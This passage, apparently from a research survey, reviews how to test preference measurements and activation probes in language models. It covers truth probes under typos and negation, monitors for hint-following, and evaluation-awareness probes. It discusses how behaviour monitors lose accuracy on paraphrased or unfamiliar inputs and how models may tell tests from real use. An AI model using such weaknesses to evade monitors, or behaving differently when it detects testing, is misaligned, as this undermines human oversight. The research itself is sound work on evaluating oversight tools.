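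On average across 16 model configurations, the rate at which models chose each version over something else rose without a dip in only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences. Yet when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. Coherence did not increase with scale either. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini 54.1%. With reasoning, they scored 58.6% and 74.3%.

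The test is strict, because one dip in seven steps counts as a failure. Suppose a perfectly coherent model's true win rate rises steadily from 20% to 80%. With 20 independent answers per step, it would pass at most about a quarter of the time because of chance dips. But Ajayi and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and found that models usually made the same choice every time, so random noise explains less of the failure rate than this calculation suggests.

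Wording could explain more of the dips, because each improvement on a ladder also changes the words, as the gender swaps do. Paraphrasing every version without improving it would show how many dips come from wording alone. Other measures do show that the models respond to the improvements. For example, a version's position on the ladder helped predict choices held back from the analysis. The results are therefore a stronger argument against precise utilities than against models having preferences at all.

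### Value conflicts and instructions

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models scenarios in which two values conflict. In one scenario, a country can gain regional power by building a dam that damages the ecosystems of its neighbours. The models answered neutrally or argued for one side in an assigned role, and GPT-4o rated how strongly each answer expressed a value. For 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the rating was highest when the role favoured the value and lowest when the role opposed it.

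This passes a directional test almost perfectly, but as with country personas, the models may only be playing the assigned role.

Cases where models resist an instruction are more informative. Zhang and colleagues also asked models to criticize each value. All ten models then rated six values negatively, including power, hedonism and tradition, but they continued to express neutral or positive views of self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). A preference that persists when a model is asked to argue against it is more likely to be a property of the model than one that changes on request.

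In another condition, the models had to make an immediate, binding decision in an emergency. Security gained priority and hedonism lost priority in all ten models. This may be sensible, since safety matters more in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues also tried three versions of the emergency prompt on Qwen3-Max, and the resulting shifts had an average correlation of 0.84. So the effect does not depend on one wording, at least in that model.

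### What evidence could decide

The best evidence would come from predicting new behaviour. A researcher could estimate a model's utilities in the neutral context and in the Reddit context, then have it write Reddit posts that require new choices about the same outcomes. If the Reddit utilities predict those choices better, the shift between contexts contains useful information and the probe should show it. If the neutral utilities predict them just as well, the shift is more likely an artefact of the questioning.

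Perhaps neither set predicts much. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) argues that researchers should test the link between utilities and behaviour instead of assuming it. It cites a study in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

Testing each context with several wordings would show whether the shifts are repeatable. If an outcome's utility has a variance of 0.09 between contexts and 0.01 between wordings of the same context, context accounts for 90% of the variance. If the two variances were equal, a single comparison between contexts would be weak evidence that context had an effect. The same design works for activation probes.

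To separate a model's preferences from its guesses about readers, one could keep the writing task but tell the model that its choice will not appear in the text. If the shift then disappeared, it was probably an adaptation to the audience. This test wouldn't be conclusive, since the model might disbelieve or ignore the instruction.

None of these experiments can determine what the word "value" should mean. A claim about what a model prefers in general requires a different test from a claim about what it prefers when writing news.

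### What to declare before testing

A researcher should therefore state the claim first and derive the expected changes from it:

| Change | Claim about the model in general | Claim about the model in a given task |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase or new option labels | No change | No change |
| Different writing task, value question | No change | Change allowed, direction stated beforehand |
| Different writing task, factual question | No change | No change |
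| Improved version of an outcome | Chosen at least as often | Chosen at least as often |

Only the second row differs, but it determines whether the results from Trhlik and colleagues count for or against a probe. Without a declaration, a researcher could count any shift as expressiveness and any lack of a shift as robustness, so a probe could never fail.

The plan should also specify the control edits and their length, the measure of change, the number of tests and the smallest shift that would matter. The number of tests is important because 300 comparisons at the 5% level would produce about 15 significant results by chance, compared with the 111 that Trhlik and colleagues found.

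Even when a model's choices are coherent, they still need to be tested for robustness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which estimates models' attitudes to risk from the logits of option labels, reports a clear distinction between coherence about economic content and invariance to irrelevant features. When it is disputed whether a context should matter, Trhlik and colleagues recommend reporting preferences together with the contexts that produced them. Averaging preferences across contexts would hide the differences between them and could describe preferences that the model shows in none of those contexts.

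## How activation probes hold up when the input changes

Training fixes the weights of an activation probe. After that, a change of input can alter the reading only by changing the activation vector h. For a linear probe the effect is easy to work out. If rewording a sentence moves its activation from h to h + δ, the score changes by

w·(h + δ) + b − (w·h + b) = w·δ

The earlier three-number example had weights w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8), a score of 1.0 and a probability of 73%. A shift of δ = (−1.0, −0.4, 0) lowers the score by 1.2 to −0.2 and the probability to 45%. The shift δ = (0.8, 0, −1.0) is longer but leaves the score at 1.0, because its weighted changes, 0.8 and −0.8, cancel. So a probe can be robust to a rewording that moves the activations a long way, as long as they move in directions that don't change the score.

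Rewording an item usually preserves its label, so a researcher can compare the probe's readings on the original and reworded versions of each item. Changing the dataset or task replaces the items, so the researcher can compare only the probe's overall performance.

### Telling a failed probe from a changed model

Suppose a truth probe does worse on statements with typos. Perhaps the model still separates true from false statements but encodes the difference in another direction, which the old weights miss. Or perhaps the typos confuse the model, and its activations no longer separate the two. Training a second probe on the altered statements helps to distinguish these cases:

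| Original probe on altered inputs | New probe trained on altered inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The original probe is robust to the change |
| Fails | Works | The information is still there, but the original probe misses it |
| Fails | Fails | The model's activations contain less of the information |

The last row is the least certain because a new probe can also fail for other reasons, such as reading the wrong layer.

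### Truth probes on altered statements

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ran the second half of this test on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their four datasets ranged from simple statements about cities and animals (True-False) to exam questions, each paired with a right or wrong answer (MMLU). They used three probes. Two read the activation at the last token, one with a linear classifier and the other with a small neural network. The third, P(True), is a questionnaire probe. It compares the probabilities the model gives to the two answer letters when asked whether the statement is correct.

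They altered the statements by adding one to five typos, inserting a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters, reordering the words to sound like the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), or translating them into French or Spanish. They also negated the statements, which reverses their truth value. They trained and tested new activation probes for each altered dataset.

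Haller and colleagues measure how unfamiliar an altered dataset is to a model by the model's average perplexity on it, which is high when the model assigns the text low probability. They checked this measure on an OLMo model, whose training data are public. Across 12 versions of the True-False dataset, perplexity correlated at −0.69 with how often the statements' six-token sequences occur in the training data.

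The outcome is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the unaltered True-False statements, all three methods reached at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B. Haller and colleagues then fitted a line to AUC against perplexity. A negative slope means that true and false statements become harder to separate as the text becomes less familiar. These are the slopes for the neural-network probe in some of the models:

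| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

Haller and colleagues write that truth representations "collapse" and that the decline is consistent across models. The results for the Llama and OLMo models fit that description, but the two Gemma models show much weaker declines, and their slopes on MMLU are slightly positive, though within the margin of error.

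It is hard to tell from these slopes how much separability a model loses. They are standardized, but an ordinary standardized slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so −5.30 must be on some other scale and can't be converted directly into lost AUC. Each slope is also the loss divided by the rise in perplexity. If two models each lose 0.10 of AUC, but perplexity rises by 40 in one and by 20 in the other, the second has a slope twice as steep. Large models usually have lower perplexity on altered text than small ones do, which may account for part of the steep slope for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. P(True), by contrast, became slightly more robust with scale in the Llama models.

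### Did the typos change the model?

Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered text, so they attribute the decline to the model. The results for P(True) support this explanation. P(True) has no trained probe weights that could be out of date, yet its slope on True-False was −0.64 for Llama-3.1-8B, steeper than the roughly −0.45 of the activation probes. The declines also don't come only from facts the model never knew. On MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, the neural-network probe's slope was −0.67, compared with −0.53 on all questions.

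Part of the decline may come from the procedure, though. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for each model on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If typos delay word recognition, the information might be easier to read a few layers later. The probes also read only the last token. Yoda word order changes that token, and stray punctuation may too. Repeating the analysis with every layer and with averages over tokens would show how much of the decline remains.

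Some of the alterations are also severe. Inserting a punctuation mark every five characters makes a sentence harder for people to read too, and Haller and colleagues acknowledge that such text is unlikely in normal use. Translation is a more natural change, and putting a statement about a city into French doesn't change whether it is true. Translation barely raised perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B, but it lowered the AUC more than the other alterations did. So perplexity doesn't capture at least one kind of unfamiliarity that affects probes.

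### Why negation gave a different result

The best-known failure of truth probes involves negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested the kind of neural-network probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. Haller and colleagues report that these probes failed to generalise even to negated versions of their training statements.

A good truth probe should reverse its reading when a statement is negated, because negation changes the statement's meaning. The failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found with negation is therefore a lack of expressiveness, in the terms used here. Robustness and expressiveness are closely related in this case, because a probe that had learned to respond to a statement's topic and ignore the word "not" would fail in the same way.

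When Haller and colleagues trained new probes on negated statements, the AUC in Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed. They conclude that the earlier failure came from the trained probes rather than the model's representations. This corresponds to the second row of the table above, although the two results being compared come from different studies. The test with new probes was also easier in that Haller and colleagues mixed all topics together, while Azaria and Mitchell tested their probes on topics absent from the training data.

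A probe trained only on negated statements might classify them correctly even if the model doesn't represent whether they are true. Suppose the activations for "Paris is not in France" still reflect the strong association between Paris and France. The probe could then learn that a strong association means "false". If it were trained on ordinary statements instead, it would learn the opposite rule. A single probe trained on both kinds would have to combine the association with the negation, so its success would be better evidence that the model represents truth.

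P(True) did worse on negated statements, even though their perplexity was no higher. So the activations contained information that the model did not fully use in its answers.

### When a paraphrase changes the behaviour itself

Paraphrasing a statement doesn't change whether it is true, but it may change how a model behaves, and therefore the correct reading for a probe that predicts behaviour. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) studied items where this happens. An activation monitor is a probe used to detect unwanted behaviour in a model. Theirs consists of small sets of extra weights inside the model, which switch on after the conversation and answer a yes-or-no question about it.

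Two Qwen3 models and two Gemma 4 models read Reddit posts and judged whether the author was in the wrong. The prompt included a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong". The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Oldfield and colleagues determined the correct answer by running the model without it. They then had GPT-5.4-nano paraphrase the posts and repeated both runs.

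The label changed for 13% to 17% of the test items, depending on the model. Oldfield and colleagues kept only items where the model followed the hint under both wordings, so each change means that the model's answer without the hint depended on the wording of the post. This instability is in the model, regardless of any monitor's output.

These items were also harder to predict from the original wording, with lower AUCs for every predictor. One simple predictor uses only how strongly the model preferred the hinted answer, assuming that a weak preference suggests the hint was decisive. It reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96 over all items, but its AUC was up to 0.275 lower on the unstable items than on the stable ones. Monitors trained on the original activations had the highest average in every model. A likely reason for the difficulty is that the model is almost undecided about these posts, so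 its answer depends on details too small for the monitor to weigh correctly.

Oldfield and colleagues also trained separate monitors on the activations from the paraphrased posts but scored them against the labels from the original wording. These monitors had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.91, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for monitors of the original runs. This gap would be a misleading measure of robustness because paraphrasing can change the correct label. Suppose 290 of 1,000 items have a positive label and paraphrasing changes 170 labels, half in each direction. A monitor that perfectly identified what the hint did in the paraphrased runs would match 205 of the 290 positive labels and 625 of the 710 negative ones, for an AUC of only 0.79. Testing such a monitor fairly requires running the model on each paraphrase and recomputing the label.

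Changing the format but not the text mattered much less. When Oldfield and colleagues packed the whole conversation into a single message, the AUC fell by between 0.004 and 0.014. But they trained a new monitor for this format too, so the result does not rule out the reliance on format that Devbunova found in evaluation-awareness probes.

### From one dataset to another

Probes used as alarms often have to work on material quite unlike their training data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* by training more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's own answer is correct. Earlier studies had disagreed about how well such probes generalise. No two of the papers that Stacey and colleagues surveyed used the same combination of test datasets, and 54% of those that tested generalisation tried only one type of shift from the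 training data.

Their framework, ProbeDrift, compares five choices of training data for each test dataset, always with 1,800 examples. It scores probes by the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). The researcher discards answers one at a time, starting with those the probe considers least reliable, and averages the correctness of the remaining answers over the whole process. This average is the area under a curve (AUC in the formula, though not the AUC used for truth probes):

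PRR = (AUC_probe − AUC_random) / (AUC_oracle − AUC_random)

The oracle discards the worst answers first. For example, with two correct and two wrong answers, the share of correct answers among those left goes from 0.50 to 0.67, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.79. Random rejection averages 0.50. A probe that discards a wrong answer, then a correct one, then the other wrong one gets 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 and 1, with an average of 0.67. Its PRR is (0.67 − 0.50)/(0.79 − 0.50), or 0.57 when calculated from the unrounded averages.

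Both the PRR and the AUC for truth probes depend only on the order of the scores. If a new dataset lowered every score by the same amount, neither would change, but an alarm with a fixed threshold might stop going off. So they cannot replace the instability measure defined earlier.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three question-answering datasets with answers of about two words. The second column gives the training data for one of them, SciQ, which contains science questions. The baseline needs no training because it is the probability that the model gave to its own answer.

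| Training data | Example for SciQ | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | SciQ | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets | Nine datasets, 200 examples each | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, same task | MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, other task | Three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
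| One dataset, other task | SamSum (summaries of chats) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

In Llama, the middle-layer probe beats the baseline only when its training data come from the test dataset. In Gemma-2-9B it falls short even then, scoring 0.58 against 0.64, and it scores between 0.11 and 0.35 with other training data. Across all the existing methods and both models, only one result under a shift beat the baseline. This was a score of 0.59 for Llama, from a method that combines a probe with the answer probability and was trained on many other datasets. The same method scored −0.14 after training on MedQUAD alone, so it would have looked robust in a study that tested only the first condition.

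Stacey and colleagues present the five conditions as increasingly distant from the test data, but the scores do not fall steadily. Training on medical questions worked worse than training on summaries. Stacey and colleagues point out that the conditions also differ in diversity, answer length and difficulty. Chance also affects the scores, because each main result comes from a single training run. In a smaller version of the test with three datasets, the middle-layer probe trained on another task scored 0.30 in the single run but averaged 0.22 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

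### What retrained probes show

ProbeDrift changes the probe's training data but keeps the test questions the same. The model's activations on those questions are therefore identical in all five conditions, which is also why the baseline stays constant. So the fall from 0.63 to 0.26 must come from differences in the probe, not from a change in how the model processed the questions.

Stacey and colleagues tested how well a probe transfers between datasets, using a simplified linear probe that reduces the activations to two dimensions. When they trained it on summaries, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.55 with correctness on those summaries, but only 0.25 on SciQ and −0.09 on the medical questions of PubMedQA. When they instead trained it separately on SciQ and PubMedQA, the correlations on held-out items from the same dataset were 0.52 and 0.35. They conclude that the activations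 still carry information about correctness, but that the relationship between the two changes from one dataset to another.

This shows that a probe can predict correctness within each dataset, but not that it uses the same information each time or that the model has any general representation of correctness. A retrained probe could rely on a cue specific to its dataset. In PubMedQA, for example, the model sometimes answers only "yes" or "no", and these answers tend to get low correctness scores, so a probe could improve its predictions somewhat just by detecting short answers. Stacey and colleagues found that separating these answers from longer ones is not enough for good performance, so this cue cannot fully explain the PubMedQA results, but other datasets may have cues that nobody has noticed.

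Two results suggest that the datasets share some signal. Training on nine other datasets gives a score of 0.46, well above chance. The baseline, which is computed from the last layer's activations with fixed weights, also works on all three short-answer datasets. Something in those activations therefore predicts correctness across datasets, but the probe trained on MedQUAD did not learn to use it. Perhaps it could not have, because the baseline multiplies the probabilities of individual tokens, and a small network that receives one averaged vector may not be able to reproduce this.

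Whether the probe or the model is unstable depends on how the input changes. When typos or unusual word order made true and false statements harder to separate, retraining the probe did not restore the separation, which suggests that the model is unstable. When the dataset changed, retraining did restore it, so the immediate problem was the old probe. The model may still contribute to that problem if it has no representation of correctness that is common across datasets.

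### Layers, tokens and training labels

Several choices in building a probe, including which layer it reads, hardly affect its score on familiar data but matter a great deal on other data. Stacey and colleagues compared layers in six models. Middle-layer probes averaged 0.59 and last-layer probes 0.55 when trained on data from the test dataset, but 0.20 and 0.05 when trained on another task. A plausible reason is that the last layer mainly prepares the next token, so its activations depend heavily on the particular words in the training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, the best layer was eight layers after the middle one.

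Averaging activations over all the answer's tokens had a similar effect. Compared with using only the last token, it raised the score from 0.57 to 0.59 on familiar data and from 0.08 to 0.20 after training on another task. Testing only on familiar data would give little reason to prefer either the middle layer or the average.

Probe capacity mattered less. In a comparison on two models, the standard probe (a small neural network) scored 0.25 after training on another task, and versions with fewer or more layers scored 0.21 to 0.24. A linear probe trained by gradient descent scored 0.26, but one whose weights were computed directly from a formula scored only 0.05. More training data did not reliably help either. Doubling it lowered the Llama probe's score from 0.30 to 0.17, while quadrupling it gave 0.32.

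The labels can matter more than any of these choices, especially for long answers. Stacey and colleagues normally label correctness with AlignScore, a model that checks whether an answer is consistent with a reference answer. By this measure the middle-layer probe scored 0.32 on long answers when trained on the same dataset, and only 0.03 to 0.12 otherwise. They then used GPT-5 as the judge of correctness for PubMedQA:

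| Labels in training | Labels in testing | Trained on PubMedQA | Trained on many other datasets | Trained on another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

The first two rows describe the same probes with the same readings. After training on many other datasets, the score is 0.04 or 0.32 depending only on which measure is used to label answers as correct. Some of the apparent failure on long answers may therefore come from errors in the labels. GPT-5 probably labels long answers more accurately, but the evidence is limited. On 50 pairs of news summaries, one of the researchers agreed with GPT-5 more often than with AlignScore, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Even with GPT-5 labels throughout, changing the training data lowers the probe's score by a third to a half.

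### Relying on the baseline for unfamiliar inputs

Since the baseline holds up where the probe does not, Stacey and colleagues combine the two in a method called Hybrid Back-Off. It first measures how far the activations for a new answer lie from those in the training data. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if the training activations vary little in that direction. The method ranks this distance among those of the N training examples and divides the rank by N + 1, which gives a number R between 0 and 1. The weight of the baseline is then

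weight of baseline = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and 1 otherwise

and the probe gets the rest. An answer closer to the training data than 80% of the training examples has R = 0.2, so the baseline counts for 70% and the probe for 30%. The method combines the two ranks of the answer, one by the probe's uncertainty and one by the baseline's.

On short answers in Llama, Hybrid Back-Off scored 0.66 with training data from the same dataset, compared with 0.63 for the probe alone and 0.57 for the baseline alone. With training data from many other datasets, it scored 0.61. In the three remaining conditions it scored 0.57, the same as the baseline, because it classified the inputs as unfamiliar and made almost no use of the probe. The method does not make the probe itself more robust.

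The probe has little influence even on familiar data. If new answers are distributed like the training examples, the probe contributes nothing to the half with R above 0.5, and its average weight over all answers is 12.5%. Adding the probe at this low weight still improves on the baseline, which suggests that it adds some information of its own.

How well Hybrid Back-Off works depends on the baseline it falls back on. On long answers the baseline scores −0.01 in Llama, about the same as guessing, and Hybrid Back-Off lowers the score on familiar data from the probe's 0.32 to 0.20. A value probe would have to fall back on questionnaire readings, which change with the format of the question.

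## Showing that an activation probe tracks the intended property

An activation probe can keep its score when inputs contain typos or are paraphrased, yet still respond to something other than its target. Expressiveness concerns whether the probe's output tracks the target property, but papers on activation probes rarely use the word in this sense. They instead report selectivity, specificity, or sensitivity to minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ in one relevant fact.

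### Training the same probe on arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes read parts of speech, such as adjective or plural noun, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45. If "dog" happened to get the tag for adverbs, it kept that tag in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

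selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real tags. But the 1,000-unit network also gets 92.8% of the random tags right, so memorising could account for much of its score on the real task. If 92% of the words in a text have their usual part of speech, a probe that identifies each word and has memorised its usual tag would score 92%, even if the activations contained nothing about grammar beyond which word is present.

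A high-capacity probe can also combine facts that the model keeps separate. Hewitt and Liang's large probe often tagged singular proper nouns, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspect that it separately detected the plural ending and the fact that the word is a name, then combined them itself, which a linear probe is less able to do.

Low capacity also has a drawback, since a simpler probe may miss information that ELMo has. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, a network scored 92.3% and a simpler probe scored 89.0%. However, the network scored even higher on the random version of this task (93.0%), so it is hard to attribute its extra 3.3 points to ELMo.

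### What selectivity leaves open

Selectivity treats accuracy on the random labels as the probe's own contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this, using a probe that works through a learned prompt. The probe got 74.48% of the random labels right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it looked like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper argues that if the accuracy on random labels came from the probe alone, the probe should be able to learn them from any activations.

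The results from Hewitt and Liang don't fit the assumption either. The same kind of linear probe learned 71.2% of the random tags from ELMo's first layer but only 65.2% from its second, presumably because words are harder to identify there. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, but it can still correct a misleading comparison. On the real tags, the linear probe scored 96.6% with ELMo's second layer and 96.3% with an untrained network, which makes training seem to have added almost nothing. The selectivities were 31.4 and 20.6, which suggests that the probe relied less on word identity with the trained model's activations.

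A probe can be highly selective because it tracks a cue that accompanies the target, so high selectivity is weaker evidence that the activations encode the target than Barez and colleagues suggest. Devbunova's first probe for evaluation awareness, which turned out to follow the format of the prompt, was about 99% accurate on its usual data. If each prompt were given a random label, no probe could do better than about 50% on new prompts. The selectivity of Devbunova's probe would therefore be close to 50 points, the maximum for two equally common labels. The probe can score this high without memorising anything because the activations do encode the format.

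Researchers can design control labels around a cue they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using only position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Suppose 80% of early activations and 20% of late ones succeed. A probe that uses only position is right 80% of the time with either set of labels, so its selectivity is zero. All 50 probes in the main comparison did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone can't explain this difference, though some other cue might.

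Noël adapted the control task to evaluation-awareness probes that are simply differences between average activations. For pairs of prompts with activations a_i and b_i, the control multiplies each difference by a random sign s_i, either +1 or −1:

d = (1/n) Σ s_i (a_i − b_i)

The resulting direction has no consistent relation to evaluation. But each published score is the largest distance from an AUC of 0.5 at any layer, and with at least 24 layers, even a meaningless direction will score well at one of them. Across four models and two prompt formats, the control's scores were 70% to 116% of the published ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the control averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. Noël concludes that such scores should be compared with the control's scores instead of with zero, but does not claim that the probes detect nothing.

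### Varying format and context separately

Random labels can't separate two real properties that usually occur together. A crossed design can, because it includes every combination of them. Devbunova's four kinds of prompt form such a design, with format (benchmark or casual) crossed with context (evaluation or deployment, meaning ordinary use). The last two columns show how many prompts each probe labelled "evaluation":

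| Format | Context | Prompts | Original probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Evaluation | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Benchmark | Deployment | ShareGPT chat messages rewritten as test questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual | Evaluation | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual | Deployment | ShareGPT chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |

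The original probe was trained on only the top and bottom rows, and the retrained probe on all four. Some of the rewritten messages accidentally included answers. The original probe labelled 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation" before Devbunova removed these and 94% to 95% afterwards, so the leaked answers had hidden part of the format effect. The original probe's results hardly differed between layers 8 and 31.

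The same four percentages measure both criteria. Comparing formats within one context gives the probe's instability, and comparing deployment with evaluation within one format gives its movement.

| Probe | Instability | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (98.8 + 94.5) / 2 = 96.65 | (4.3 + 0.0) / 2 = 2.15 |
| Retrained | (1.5 + 7.2) / 2 = 4.35 | (91.3 + 100.0) / 2 = 95.65 |

On the two datasets that researchers normally use, the probes are indistinguishable.

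Devbunova concludes that the standard method doesn't reliably separate context from format, but doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness. Devbunova also says that the retrained probe learned the underlying concept, but the probe may only tell the four sources apart. The MuTual lines contain little to suggest a test, so the probe probably recognises them by their style or by their length, since they are shorter than the other prompts. The retrained probe also labelled none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as "evaluation", although these are test items too.

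### Which reading would have been correct?

Devbunova labels each prompt by the source of its text, but a probe for evaluation awareness is meant to detect whether the model represents itself as being tested. A chat message rewritten as a question with four options keeps its chat label, even though the model may well represent it as a test.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Devbunova's prompts to test how well models themselves tell evaluation from deployment. Across 32 valid runs, the best AUC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova probed, scored 0.491, no better than guessing. It correctly classified more than 90% of the evaluation prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the rewritten chat messages.

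Llama's own answers thus contained the same error as the original probe's readings. If the probe is meant to track how the model classifies the prompt's origin, the original probe's 94.5% may be roughly correct and the retrained probe's 7.2% wrong. If it is meant to track the prompt's true origin, the retrained probe is better. The crossed design shows what a probe responds to, but the researcher still has to choose which of these two properties it should track.

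### Building a probe from matched pairs

A researcher can also try to keep format out of a probe by building it from matched prompts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic. One prompt in a pair might begin "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The probe is the average difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token. In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, it separated real chat messages from items in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer.

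Although the probe is built from matched pairs, the chat messages and MASK items it is tested on differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that a probe built this way is unlikely to pick up such differences. That is plausible but untested, and running the probe on Devbunova's four datasets would be an easy way to check.

They compared it with random directions, whose AUC stayed near 0.5. The average would be near 0.5 for any data, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely and their AUCs add up to 1, so the narrow spread they report at each layer is more informative. But they chose the best layer for the real probe, so a fair comparison would also choose the best layer for each random direction, as Noël's control does.

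The results for one of the models, Nemotron, are a clearer warning. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the probe's readings over all tokens, the AUC in the middle layers was about 0.3. An unsigned measure would count this as a success because the probe did separate the two sets, but the direction was the opposite of the one it had shown on two other benchmarks.

Matched pairs also leave open how to word the announcement of the test. Noël tried 36 combinations of announcements. Directions built with the same announcements but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction). Directions built with different announcements had a similarity of only 0.37. Adding more wordings might therefore improve such a probe, while adding more tasks with the same wording would hardly improve it.

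### Swapping the roles of two states

An even stricter test reverses a single fact and requires the probe's prediction to reverse too. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) used pairs of inputs that differ in one fact to study whether a model's activations contain the path it doesn't choose. Gemma-4-31B-it read the rules of a small imaginary world, where moves A and B lead through a series of states to different rewards, and then chose a move. The probe used the activation just before the answer to identify a state on the path the model did not choose.

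In the original task, the second step offered only two states, one on each path, so a probe could identify the unchosen state without detecting it directly, by recognising the chosen state and selecting the other. On pairs of related worlds, a control that used this method got both worlds right 81.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the probe that decoded the unchosen state directly.

In the new version, the unchosen path splits. In one world, state X leads to a reward and state Y to a dead end, and in the partner world these outcomes are swapped. The best move, the chosen path, the state names and the number of times each name occurs stay the same. The probe has to pick the state that leads to the reward. If it picks the same state in both worlds, it is right in only one of them, so its accuracy is exactly 50%.

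This probe compares the activation before the answer with the activations where the model read each state's name. The name activations could themselves reveal the answer. In "late" pairs, the swapped rules come after the names, so the name activations are identical in both worlds, as Sion verified. In "early" pairs, the swapped rules come before the names, so the name activations can differ.

| Test | Accuracy | Chance |
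|---|---|---|
| Unchosen path, late pairs | 52.1% | 50% |
| Unchosen path, early pairs | 70.3% | 50% |
| State on the chosen path, 12 candidates | 88.6% | about 8% |

The late result is compatible with chance (p = 0.18). For early pairs, a control using only the name activations scored 44.5%, so the probe's success on those pairs seems to depend on combining the name activations with the activation before the answer.

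The last row checks that the probe could read something. The check matters because Sion's first probe couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt named explicitly. An early run of the role-swap test scored only 39.9% on this check, and Sion treated that run as inconclusive. Passing the check makes the late result more informative, but it doesn't show that the model has no representation of the unchosen path. Another probe might find one, and Sion never ran a confirmatory test.

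Sion switched from counting the pairs in which both predictions are right to measuring accuracy per world, because the pair count's 25% chance level assumes two independent guesses. A probe that guesses at random in one world and always gives the opposite answer in the other gets both right half the time and both wrong half the time. In a simulation of such guessing, comparing the pass rate with 25% produced a false discovery every time. Measured per world, this probe's accuracy is 50%, which is the chance level.

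### Information that the model may not use

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that researchers can decode the property from the activations, not that the model uses it. As Sion notes, Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can accurately decode properties that a model doesn't need for its task.

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in the same year, tests for use by removing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. For a linear probe with weights w, one can remove the part of each activation that lies along w:

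h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

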